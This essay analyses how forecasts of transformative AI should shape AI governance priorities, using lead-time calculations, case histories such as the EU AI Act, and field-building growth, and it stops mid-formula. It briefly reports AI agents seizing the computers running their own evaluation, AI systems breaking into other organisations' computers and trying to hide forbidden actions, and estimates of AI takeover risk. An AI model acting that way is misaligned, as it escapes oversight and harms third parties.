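# How AI timelines change AI governance priorities

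## What AI timelines are and what they are meant to decide

An AI timeline is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. People who work on AI policy use these estimates to decide what to do first, including which laws to draft, whom to train, and how fast to spend. The full estimate is a probability distribution over possible years, and any single year a forecaster names is only a summary of it. Forecasters disagree by decades, and some of the best known moved their estimates by a year or more during 2026.

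### Naming the milestone

A timeline means little unless its author says what is supposed to arrive. The most useful milestone for planning is transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change civilisation. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, argued for this milestone in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026). Ord's examples are AI that doubles the pace of scientific progress, AI that could take over from humanity if its goals were wrong, and AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable. The arrival date is the year in which AI crosses this threshold, which nobody knows in advance. Most plans need to produce results before then, because the upheaval would probably disrupt any results that came later. Ord accepts that the threshold is vague, but people can plan for it without agreeing on exactly when it is crossed.

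Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the more familiar term. It loosely means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, but definitions vary widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave its panel of forecasters a demanding one. The system must be on sale and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, must beat a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The forecasting site Metaculus uses a looser definition in its question about the first "general AI system". *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, criticises the Metaculus definition on two grounds. It includes robotics, which lags behind, so meeting it may be harder than doing remote office work. It also leaves out long independent projects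 and new scientific insight, so a system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

Some forecasters instead predict when AI R&D will be automated, meaning that AI systems can do all the research that improves AI. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, tracks an earlier milestone called the Automated Coder, which a leading company reaches when it would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Automated AI R&D could come well before transformative AI or only months before it, depending on the length of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Two people's timelines can therefore differ by a decade even if they disagree about little besides how long takeoff lasts.

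### Reading a distribution

*T* is the arrival date, and *F(t)* is the probability that *T* falls in or before year *t*. The median is the year at which *F* reaches 50%. The mode is the most likely year. The 80% interval runs from the year at which *F* reaches 10% to the year at which it reaches 90%, so there is a one-in-five chance that arrival falls outside it.

These numbers can lie far apart. Ord's essay reproduces the distribution that Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, held in early 2026 for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The distribution peaked in 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some year after 2050. The median is later than the peak because the distribution cannot extend into the past but has a long tail of later years. Although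 Kokotajlo has a reputation for expecting AI very soon, he put 28% on the current US presidential term, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after and 24% on everything later.

Ord's own distribution for transformative AI has a similar shape but is much wider. Its median is 2038, and its 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years ahead. Ord puts the chance of arrival within five years at about one in five.

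Ord thinks everyone's distribution should be roughly this broad, for two reasons. Well-informed people disagree, so giving a narrow estimate requires great confidence that equally informed people are wrong. Individual forecasters are also unsure. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil each gave a distribution for when AI would be able to replace 99% of the remote jobs that existed then. Their medians were far apart, but their distributions overlapped heavily, and Ord suggests that averaging their probabilities for each year would give a reasonable forecast. Since then, Kokotajlo's distribution has moved later and Erdil's earlier.

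The argument from disagreement is weaker when new evidence comes in, since forecasters who have not yet taken it into account deserve less weight. A lot of new evidence came in during the second half of 2026.

### Where forecasts stand in late 2026

As of December 2026, AI agents can do long pieces of skilled work with little supervision. On a benchmark of jobs that clients had given to freelancers, each taking about ten hours, AI systems completed fewer than 2% acceptably in late 2025 and about 40% a year later, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). In September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament, for the first time, as Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported. In October, AI brought a surge of new mathematics. AI agents that OpenAI was testing also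 took control of the computers running their own evaluation.

The shortest detailed timeline comes from the AI Futures Project. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive during 2027. This is, roughly, AI good enough that a company would prefer it alone to the world's best human researchers working without AI. The authors each estimated the chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028, and their answers ranged from 35% to 65%. Kokotajlo is among them, so this update replaces the distribution in Ord's essay, which had a median of 2030 for the same milestone.

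The main cause of the change was a report by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (1.3 to 3 times was plausible), and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, even under the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%. When they kept only the model runs that matched the new figure, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

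This is good evidence that the earlier forecast was too slow. It is weaker evidence for any particular month, because the February date comes from the model that had just failed, and the forecasters could not yet explain why. They also published quickly and warned of possible errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

The group's estimates have moved both later and earlier. Kokotajlo's median for when AI could do 99% of remote jobs was once 2027, then became later. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the group judged that events were moving at 70–90% of the speed in *AI 2027*; by November it thought the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of that scenario.

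Since August, the AI Futures Project has forecast what happens if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. Anyone deciding whether to press for a slowdown needs this forecast, because it describes what happens without one. Planners need an unconditional forecast to judge whether a five-year training programme will finish in time. That forecast is somewhat later because it allows for the chance that governments or companies slow development.

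Paul Christiano's warning of November 2026 concerns a different event, an AI takeover, in which AI systems pursue goals of their own and decide what happens in the world, and people can no longer stop them. Christiano helped invent the technique of training chatbots on human feedback, led safety work at the US government's main AI agency, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) quotes the warning: "there is a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, put the chance at roughly a coin flip if companies built AI as fast as they could, and hoped for better than that. Christiano has no mathematical model behind these numbers and calls any figure a subjective opinion. Infobae reports that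 in September the estimates were 4% within one year and 15% within three.

A forecast of AI takeover implies a minimum chance of arrival by the same date, though it doesn't give a full timeline. AI that takes over has passed Ord's threshold by definition, so a 15% chance of takeover within three years implies at least a 15% chance of arrival in that time. If half of all arrivals led to takeover, the implied chance of arrival would be 30%, and if fewer did, it would be higher. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, gives a timeline directly. In *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, he expects full superintelligence in roughly two to three years.

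Larger groups give later dates. The Metaculus community's median for the first general AI system was August 2032, with about 1,800 forecasters taking part, in a copy of the site that Longterm Wiki had stored by April 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May, using the demanding definition of AGI. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Supposing that this happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events, gave 2047. The condition makes these dates look earlier than they are. Multiplying by 80% leaves roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the panel's unconditional median falls some years after 2050. (The sum is rough, since it combines the medians of separate answers.)

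The recent record of AI forecasts justifies moving the panel's dates earlier. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public had expected much slower progress than occurred, and AI experts somewhat slower. Company leaders had expected slightly faster progress, and events they predicted within six months tended to take between six and eighteen. The Forecasting Research Institute's own survey contains a small example of underestimation. Its experts expected that by the end of 2026 AI would manage software tasks of 3.4 hours with 80% reliability, but METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey had closed. This record does not show how much earlier the panel's dates should be, because the scored forecasts concerned abilities about a year ahead, and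 a system that passes tests may still be some way from transforming an economy.

Ord rests the case for a later date largely on that gap. In an interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, recorded on 2 July 2026, Ord kept the median at 2038 and described the milestone as the deadline for having an impact. AI research may need rare creative ideas as well as a long series of small improvements, and Ord thought that models had so far shown no sign of producing such ideas. Even a superintelligent system might resemble a brilliant new graduate, who could get an entry-level job in any field but lacks the experience for senior work. Ord thought reaching senior competence could take anywhere from six months to twenty years, depending on the job. Ord also could not rule out transformative AI within nine months.

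The interview came before October's mathematics and METR's report. Both bear on the first argument because they suggest that AI already speeds up research a good deal. They are much weaker evidence of how long a very capable system needs to learn a senior job, so someone could accept the AI Futures Project's entire forecast for automated research and still expect, as Ord does, that the wider economy will change more slowly. This only partly defends Ord's position, because his milestone includes the ability to take over the world, which an AI might acquire without first learning to run a large company.

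### The decisions that depend on the date

AI governance means the laws, institutions, company rules and agreements that shape how AI is built and used, and the work of designing them. Direct work, such as drafting a law or testing a model, deals with the problem itself. Field-building increases the number and skill of people who can do direct work, through courses, fellowships, recruitment and new organisations. Field-building is slow. In the Forethought essay, Ord recalls that the phrase "AI governance" meant nothing to him ten years ago, when Allan Dafoe was trying to found the field. Hundreds of people now work in it, and governments compete to hire them.

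If transformative AI is near, does slow field-building still make sense, or should everyone who can do direct work do it at once? If it is far off, should funders and governments deprioritise AI governance, meaning give it less money, labour or attention now than it would otherwise get, though not necessarily none? The quick answers to these questions cannot both hold for every date. If a near date makes it too late to build a field and a distant date makes it too early, hardly any date is left at which building one would be right.

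Whether an argument from AI timelines to governance priorities holds depends on lead time, leverage and neglectedness. Lead time is the time between starting a piece of work and its having an effect. Leverage is how much a given effort changes the outcome if transformative AI arrives at a given date. Neglectedness is how few people and resources already address a problem, and it tends to make each addition more valuable. The arrival date affects all three, sometimes in ways that favor different priorities. An early arrival leaves less time for slow projects, but it also means fewer people are working on the problem, so each of them may matter more.

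Take a planner in December 2026 with the following timeline for transformative AI. The figures are invented for illustration and represent no forecaster's view.

| Arrival of transformative AI (invented figures) | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Within 3 years | 25% | 25% |
| In 3 to 10 years | 35% | 60% |
| In 10 to 20 years | 20% | 80% |
| Later | 20% | 100% |

If the 35% is spread evenly over its seven years, the median falls eight years out, around the end of 2034. That is earlier than Ord's median and later than the dates the AI Futures Project now gives. A planner who prepared only for 2034 would be ignoring a one-in-four chance that transformative AI arrives before the end of 2029 and a two-in-five chance that it has not arrived by the end of 2036. The same planner therefore has to address both questions at once, from the same budget.

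## Lead times: whether governance work pays off in time

The most direct way for a date to change a priority is to make slow work finish too late. Suppose a project has a lead time of *L* years. It is worth a fixed amount *V* if it takes effect before transformative AI arrives, and nothing if it takes effect afterwards. Its expected value today is

*V* × P(*T* > *L*) = *V* × [1 − *F*(*L*)]

with *T* and *L* both counted in years from now. The second factor is the chance that the work is in time. For the planner with the invented timeline, a project with a three-year lead keeps 75% of its value, one with a ten-year lead keeps 40%, and one with a twenty-year lead keeps 20%.

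The ratio of these discounts determines how much more valuable a slower project must be to beat a faster one. A ten-year project has to be about 1.9 times as valuable as a three-year one (75 divided by 40), and a twenty-year project 3.75 times. Gaps of that size are common. In the Forethought essay, Ord observes that a person's best option is often several times better than the second best. He therefore guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to pay off should stick with it about half the time, even after allowing for AI timelines.

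After writing *The Precipice*, a book on the largest risks to humanity, Ord assumed for a while that there was no time for another. A book takes about five years to have a real effect, including planning, finding a publisher, writing, waiting for publication, and a year or more for readers to act on it. Ord puts the chance of arrival within that time at one in five, so a new book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have, and a 20% discount rarely reverses a choice.

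The discount depends heavily on which timeline the author uses. The middle of the AI Futures Project's estimates is about a 50% chance of AI better than top experts before 2028. If such AI transforms the world promptly, a book begun in December 2026 has less than an even chance of being in time. It would then have to be more than twice as good as something that takes effect immediately, though some books would be.

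The formula gives no value to work that finishes after arrival, though a law that comes into force late may still do some good. If late work keeps a share *r* of its value, the expected value becomes *V* × [P(*T* > *L*) + *r* × P(*T* ≤ *L*)]. With *r* at 25%, the planner's ten-year project keeps 55% of its value instead of 40%. The formula also treats *V* as fixed, but *V* may depend on the arrival date, since leverage does. Finally, no one knows *L* exactly. A planner who thinks lead times of three and six years are equally likely should average the two discounts, 75% and 60%, and use 67.5%.

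### Treating the median as a deadline

Most governance work delivers its benefits over years. If *b(t)* is the benefit per year that a project delivers *t* years from now, its expected value is

∫ *b(t)* × P(*T* > *t*) d*t*

so each year's benefit counts in proportion to the chance that transformative AI has not yet arrived.

Some planners skip this calculation and treat their median as a deadline. If their median is 2034, they drop a project that would reach full strength in 2035 and spend months looking for a faster one. They lose the benefits the project would have delivered before 2035, and they ignore the half of their distribution that lies beyond the median.

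In an invented example, a new body for testing AI models delivers nothing for two years, 2 units of benefit a year for the next six, and 5 units a year for four years after that. Its best years begin at the planner's median, eight years out. If arrival is spread evenly within each band of the timeline, the 12 units delivered before the median are worth 7.8 in expectation and the 20 units delivered after it are worth 8.3, for a total of 16.1. A quicker project that delivers 3 units a year for three years, starting one year from now, is worth 7.2. A planner who enforces the deadline and chooses the quick project therefore gives up more than half the available value. Even the testing body's benefits before the median are worth more than the entire quick project.

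Changes in a forecast still matter, though less often than people assume. Suppose new evidence raises the planner's chance of arrival within three years from 25% to 50%, and the other bands shrink in proportion. A three-year project now keeps 50% of its value and a ten-year project 27%. Both have lost a third, so the choice between them is unchanged. A one-year project falls only from 92% to 83%, a loss of about a tenth, so it has gained relative to both. News that AI may arrive very soon is therefore a reason to move towards work that produces results within months, but it is not, on its own, a reason to swap a ten-year project for a three-year one. A higher chance of arrival in five to eight years would be a reason to make that swap.

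### How long governance measures have taken

The European Union's AI Act is the best-documented slow case. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021. It sorts AI systems by risk and puts the heaviest duties on "high-risk" ones, such as software for recruitment or for judging creditworthiness. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) sets out the dates. The EU published the final law in July 2024, and it takes effect in stages. Bans on a few practices, such as social scoring, applied from February 2025, and duties on the makers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, from August 2025. The main high-risk duties were due in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved them to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices and lifts. The last stage will take effect more than seven years after the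 proposal.

Late technical standards caused much of the delay. A company that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the law, so companies wanted the standards before the duties began. The Commission asked the European standards bodies for them in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard in October 2026, with the rest still in development. Member states were also late in naming the authorities that would enforce the rules (Hunton, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

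The EU AI Act's deadlines could slip again. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another delay, because legislators chose fixed dates instead of tying them to the publication of standards. But the original dates were also fixed, and they were postponed. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the duties themselves are excessive and that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". If Raposo is right about the duties, the pressure to postpone them will return in 2027.

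Rules on the most powerful AI took less than seven years. The 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. The Council and the Parliament added one while they were considering the bill, and it took effect three years before the last of the high-risk duties will. New rules can also take effect much faster when they are added to an existing law. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act, went from proposal to force in about eight months. It added a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, which applied from December 2026, about a year after the Commission proposed the amendment. The Act's first bans took almost four years.

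The Commission has not yet requested standards for general-purpose models and points companies to a Code of Practice instead. Independent experts began drafting the code in the autumn of 2024, and the Commission published it in July 2025, far sooner than the standards bodies delivered anything. But the code has less legal force than a standard, because following it does not give a company the presumption of compliance.

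California was quicker, taking almost two years from the first bill to a law in effect. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts for advice. Wiener introduced a less strict bill, SB 53, in January 2025, and it drew on the experts' report. It makes the developers of the largest models publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Newsom signed it that September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Counting only the year since SB 53 was introduced would understate the lead time.

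The UK did not need a new law to create its AI Security Institute. The government announced a taskforce on AI models in April 2023, with £100 million in funding, and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November (it was renamed in 2025). The institute published its first test results in May 2024, about a year after the taskforce was announced. It has depended on companies agreeing to let it test their models, since no law requires them to.

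Even the United Nations' advisory and discussion bodies on AI have taken about two years to start work. Member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement that covers AI, in September 2024. A year later, Secretary-General António Guterres launched a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an open call for candidates for a 40-member scientific panel, and praised the pace, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Offers Platform to Build Safe Systems*. In June 2026 the panel issued a warning about catastrophic harm, and the Dialogue first met in July, according to the United Nations.

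Two binding nuclear treaties took very different amounts of time. The Partial Test Ban Treaty came into force in October 1963, five years after the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain opened talks on a nuclear test ban. A convention that obliges states to notify one another of nuclear accidents came into force only six months after the Chernobyl reactor accident of April 1986.

The last column of the table applies the planner's invented timeline to each lead time, as if someone began a similar measure now.

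| Measure | Start | Effect | Lead time | Value kept (invented timeline) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, first bans | April 2021 | February 2025 | 3.8 years | 71% |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2025 | 4.3 years | 69% |
| EU AI Act, stand-alone high-risk systems | April 2021 | December 2027 | 6.6 years | 57% |
| EU AI Act, high-risk AI in products | April 2021 | August 2028 | 7.3 years | 54% |
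| EU Digital Omnibus | November 2025 | July 2026 | 0.7 years | 94% |
| California SB 53, from its own introduction | January 2025 | January 2026 | 1 year | 92% |
| California SB 53, from the earlier bill | February 2024 | January 2026 | 1.9 years | 84% |
| UK AI Security Institute | April 2023 | November 2023 | 0.5 years | 96% |
| UN Global Dialogue, first meeting | September 2024 | July 2026 | 1.8 years | 85% |
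| Partial Test Ban Treaty | October 1958 | October 1963 | 4.9 years | 65% |
| Convention on early notification of nuclear accidents | April 1986 | October 1986 | 0.5 years | 96% |

Even the slowest measure keeps more than half its value on this timeline. But the table overstates the value of governance work because it includes only attempts that succeeded. SB 1047, for example, has no lead time because it never took effect. The expected value of a bill started today is the value it would keep if it passed, multiplied by its chance of passing.

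### Preparation and adoption

The lead times run from six months to seven years partly because they measure different things. Lead time includes both preparation and adoption. Preparation means working out what a measure should contain, which includes drafting the text, developing tests and finding people who can run them (training those people can take years). Adoption means getting those in power to agree to the measure and put it into force. The EU passed its law before the standards were ready, so much of its delay was preparation that came after adoption.

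A crisis can greatly shorten the time needed to adopt a policy, but it does little to shorten the time needed to prepare one. The American political scientist John Kingdon gave the standard account of this in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which drew on interviews with people who worked on US health and transport policy. He described three largely independent streams: problems gain and lose attention, specialists develop solutions whether or not anyone is asking for them, and political moods and governments change. A policy window opens when a problem becomes pressing or the politics shifts, and it usually closes soon. Specialists who already have a worked-out proposal can attach it to the problem while the window is open, but those who start drafting then tend to finish after it has closed.

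Chernobyl fits this account closely. The Soviet government did not tell its neighbours about the accident, and Swedish instruments detected the fallout two days later. Experts from many states negotiated the notification convention in about four weeks that summer, and states adopted it in September. They could move so fast because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on the same subject in January 1985. Governments had left those guidelines voluntary, but after the accident they were willing to make them binding.

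A convention on reactor safety came into force only in 1996, ten years after Chernobyl, even though the agency had technical safety standards well before the accident. Governments were slow to accept binding obligations on their own power stations. A finished text is therefore necessary for quick adoption but may not be enough, especially where a rule limits what a powerful state does at home.

The test ban had a similar history. Since 1958, scientists from both blocs had studied how to detect nuclear explosions at a distance. After the Cuban missile crisis frightened both sides in October 1962, negotiators met in Moscow in July 1963 and settled the treaty in less than two weeks. They left out underground tests because they still disagreed about how to verify a ban on them. The 1996 treaty that covers those tests has still not come into force.

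Preparing a measure early can shorten its lead time if a crisis later speeds up adoption. Suppose a measure needs two years of preparation and then five years of ordinary politics. With this seven-year lead time, it keeps 55% of its value on the planner's timeline. If a crisis comes once the draft is ready and cuts adoption to six months, the lead time falls to two and a half years and the measure keeps 79%. Such crises may also be more likely if transformative AI arrives early, since AI systems that are close to transforming the world can cause larger accidents. Lead times would then be shorter in the scenarios that leave the least time, and the simple formula, which treats *L* and *T* as unrelated, would undervalue a prepared draft.

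AI may have had such a window in 2026. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers, mostly during security tests, and OpenAI halted the release of a new model over safety concerns. It adds that calls for caution won wider support after these events. Within the industry, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September and in November proposed mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders. It is still unclear how much law will result.

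Governments can also act within days if they already hold the legal power, but the results then depend on how well they have prepared. The commentator thezvi, in *AI #176 Part 2*, quotes press reports from mid-2026 that the White House was using emergency powers to stall the release of the most advanced models, while a departing adviser ruled out any formal licensing system under President Trump. The policy took almost no time to adopt, but there was no agreed procedure for deciding which models to hold back or for how long, and thezvi objects that the outcome was opaque and arbitrary.

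At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General Guterres asked states to develop, within a year, a "principles-based multilateral framework for AI risk management" with independent oversight, according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). On the planner's invented timeline, work with a one-year lead time keeps 92% of its value, so the deadline makes sense if states can meet it. Political attention has grown, with 135 leaders raising concerns about AI at the UN's annual gathering in 2026, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

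A year is plausible for a statement of principles, since the UN already has a scientific panel and a forum to build on, but judging by the record above, it is much too short for a treaty with inspections. According to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*, the summit sought common principles and methods that countries could adapt to their own systems. It was not trying to write such a treaty. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to carry the request through.

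Even if states agree on a text, preparing to carry it out may be harder. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that Guterres wants credible, independent ways of evaluating powerful AI systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. Few countries could provide either now. Mediafax cites a UN count of about 500 teams that can respond to AI incidents in high-income countries and six in low-income countries.

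### Choosing work by its payoff date

AI companies can act faster than governments because they don't need anyone else's consent. Amodei's November announcement included a delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model, which the company could impose on itself. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, a method for finding weaknesses in its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons that would match all the outside participants in its reward programme. It met the goal on 6 October 2026 with an automated system, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). Such automation shortens preparation, and may shorten it further as AI improves.

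Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models as they work, has gone further and now selects its research largely by how soon it is likely to help. The team's long-term aim had been to understand a model's mechanisms completely by breaking them into parts that people can interpret. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on 3 December, explains that over the past year the team moved towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. On the planner's timeline, an 18-month project keeps about 88% of its value, while a ten-year programme to explain a model in full would keep 40%.

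Arrival dates are only part of the explanation, and Lindsey's main reasons concern the present. AI systems have attacked real organisations and tried to hide forbidden actions, and Anthropic needs to find out why. Newer models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their written reasoning catches less. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce. Translating a model's internal activity into text works well enough to feed the monitors Anthropic runs on its products, but not well enough for the company to rely on them as its main defence. In the formula's terms, *V* rose for the quick work and fell for the slow work, and the slow work would have become a lower priority even if the team's timeline had stayed the same.

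Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar shift a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, 2025) describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that stand directly in the way of AGI going well, with experiments to measure progress. That was months before the AI Futures Project's latest forecast, so the autumn's evidence of faster progress cannot have started the trend. Amodei was already describing a race against time in 2025, when he wrote of the chance to succeed at interpretability before models reach an overwhelming level of power.

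Two leading teams have now made the same choice, which affects the choice other groups face. If transformative AI takes fifteen years, a fuller understanding of how models work could be very valuable, but fewer people are now pursuing it. More generally, Ord thinks that people who work on the AI transition probably undervalue projects that need five years or more. A university group with no products to monitor might reasonably take up the agenda that Anthropic has scaled back, even if it shares Anthropic's timeline. Anthropic's team has kept some basic research on how models think and generalise.

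## When it pays to grow a large field of experts

New experts take time to find and train, so field-building, like slow legislation, is less useful if advanced AI arrives soon. But experts, unlike laws, can recruit and train other experts, so a recruit's value rises with the number of years left. The simple lead-time formula leaves this out because it uses a fixed value for each project. Whether field-building is worthwhile depends on how soon recruits become useful and how fast their number then grows.

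### Ord's case for building first

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord worked out which kinds of labour do more good early and which do more good late. The paper is about every threat that could permanently destroy humanity's prospects, with AI as the main example.

The reason to wait is nearsightedness, meaning that the further off a threat is, the less anyone can tell about its form, its likelihood or the best way to reduce it. Ord imagines a researcher who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safe. It may later turn out that AI was not the biggest danger, that the researcher worked on the wrong part of the AI problem, that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway, or that policy mattered more. Nobody could blame the researcher for not knowing this, but the same work done later would have depended less on luck.

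Four other effects favour early work. Ord calls them course setting, self-improvement, growth and serial depth. A change of course does more good the sooner it happens, because all later work then goes in a better direction. Self-improvement, such as getting a degree or running an organisation better, has longer to bring benefits if it comes early, provided that it lasts and needs little upkeep.

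Growth means spending labour now to have more of it later. Money invested in the stock market might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades. Recruiting people who go on to recruit others can expand a movement by more than 10% a year, and Ord thought an extra hour of recruiting early on could well produce a hundred hours of labour later. Serial depth is the need to finish one stage of a task before starting the next, as with the floors of a skyscraper. Ord was least sure about this effect, because the examples he knew from business involved a couple of years at most.

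Ord concluded that people should give more of the next decade to course setting, self-improvement and growth, and more of the following decades to research on specific risks. Money, political influence and committed supporters are useful whichever threat turns out to matter, so the difficulty of foreseeing threats hardly reduces their value. He guessed that specific research done in 2014 might have less than a tenth of the expected value of research done later, while labour spent on growth or on finding a better direction might produce ten times as much value.

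Those guesses assumed a long wait. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute surveyed 174 experts, and the median respondent gave AI an even chance of reaching roughly human level by 2040. Among respondents from the 100 leading researchers, the median was 2050. Ord therefore expected most of the AI risk to lie 25 to 35 years ahead. He also accepted some early research to help the movement grow, because a movement that stays abstract for too long has trouble raising money, keeping its members and earning academic respect.

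Ord's current median is 2038, which puts the halfway point between the essay and arrival in 2026. If AI better than top experts arrives at the end of 2027, about nine-tenths of the time from the essay to arrival has passed. Either way, the decade Ord set aside for building is over.

Events since 2014 support the warning about nearsightedness. GovAI's director recalls in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) that when the AI governance research centre began ten years ago, the most impressive AI systems were "more or less toys" that played Go and Atari games. The design behind today's language models dates from 2017. Legislators had to extend even the EU's 2021 proposal to cover general-purpose models, and detailed rules drafted in 2014 would have needed far more revision.

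It is harder to tell whether people did enough building. In 2026 a curator on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, drew attention again to Ord's essay, which had been cross-posted there from the Global Priorities Project. The curator asked whether the movement should have put more of the past decade into funding, power, general expertise and the size of the community. One reader was reluctant to question what looked like a marked success, but thought the movement still lacked the talent and power that big problems demand, and had several times drained people and money from things that were growing well. Another based their answer mainly on the view that people with short timelines have too much influence on the debate. These are only a few self-selected replies, but the second shows that people's judgment of the past decade can depend heavily on their AI timelines.

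Current shortages are better evidence that the field is too small. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports more promising projects than people to work on them, and GovAI describes expertise inside governments as uncomfortably scarce. Part of this shortage is recent, because funding has grown faster than anyone can train people to use it.

### How fast the field has grown

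*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that AI safety organisations had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. About 600 did technical research, and about 500 worked on governance, policy or advocacy. The technical headcount has grown by about 21% a year since 2010, doubling roughly every three and a half years. The governance, policy and advocacy headcount grew by roughly the same number of people each year until about 2023 and has grown faster since.

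The totals are rough because the analysis relies on searches to find organisations and on their websites to estimate staff numbers. It misses many academics and Chinese groups, and probably counts too many people at some of the broader institutes. A staff member at a Cambridge centre listed with 25 staff commented that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. The apparent rise in governance staff from 100 to 500 in three years may partly reflect a longer list of organisations. But the number of researchers who list AI governance as their field on Google Scholar rose from 45 to over 300 in the same period, so much of the growth must be real.

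Ord describes AI governance going in ten years from one advocate, Allan Dafoe, to hundreds of practitioners, which implies growth of about 80% a year. A field can grow that fast only while it is tiny, since another decade at the same rate would turn 500 people into nearly 180,000. Ord also chose an example that had succeeded, and AI progress helped the field grow because AI became impressive enough to attract people and make governments want to hire them.

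Ord's other example has the same problem. In 2009, he and the philosopher William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. It now has more than 10,000 members, and in the Forethought essay Ord estimates that it has done thousands of times as much good as his own donations alone would have done.

Slower growth also compounds, but it takes longer to produce large returns. At 20% a year, one unit of labour becomes 1.7 units after three years, 4.3 after eight, 10.7 after thirteen and about 95 after twenty-five. At that rate, Ord's tenfold guess fits an arrival at least thirteen years away, and a hundredfold return fits the 25 to 35 years he expected in 2014. A planner whose median arrival date is eight years away should expect about a fourfold return.

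Michael Dickens, who writes about how donors should time their spending, adapted one of his models from money to labour and got an extreme answer. He assumed that the field had 1% of the labour it would need, that capacity-building (his term for recruiting and training) returned 20% a year, and that the median date for AGI was 2050. The best schedule was to do only capacity-building until 2050 and then devote about 30% of each decade's labour to research. This is mostly because a field that grows by 20% a year takes about 25 years to get from 1% of the required size to all of it.

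Dickens then changed the model so that people who did research stayed in the field afterwards, instead of being used up. The first three decades still went entirely to capacity-building, though he was not sure he had modelled the change correctly. Both versions assume that growth never slows. In both, nobody does research for decades, and it is hard to see who would train the recruits or what would attract them.

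### Where growth stops

A field may run out of interested people, money or teachers, and a recruit is worth much less once it does. In a common model of such growth,

d*N*/d*t* = *gN*(1 − *N*/*K*)

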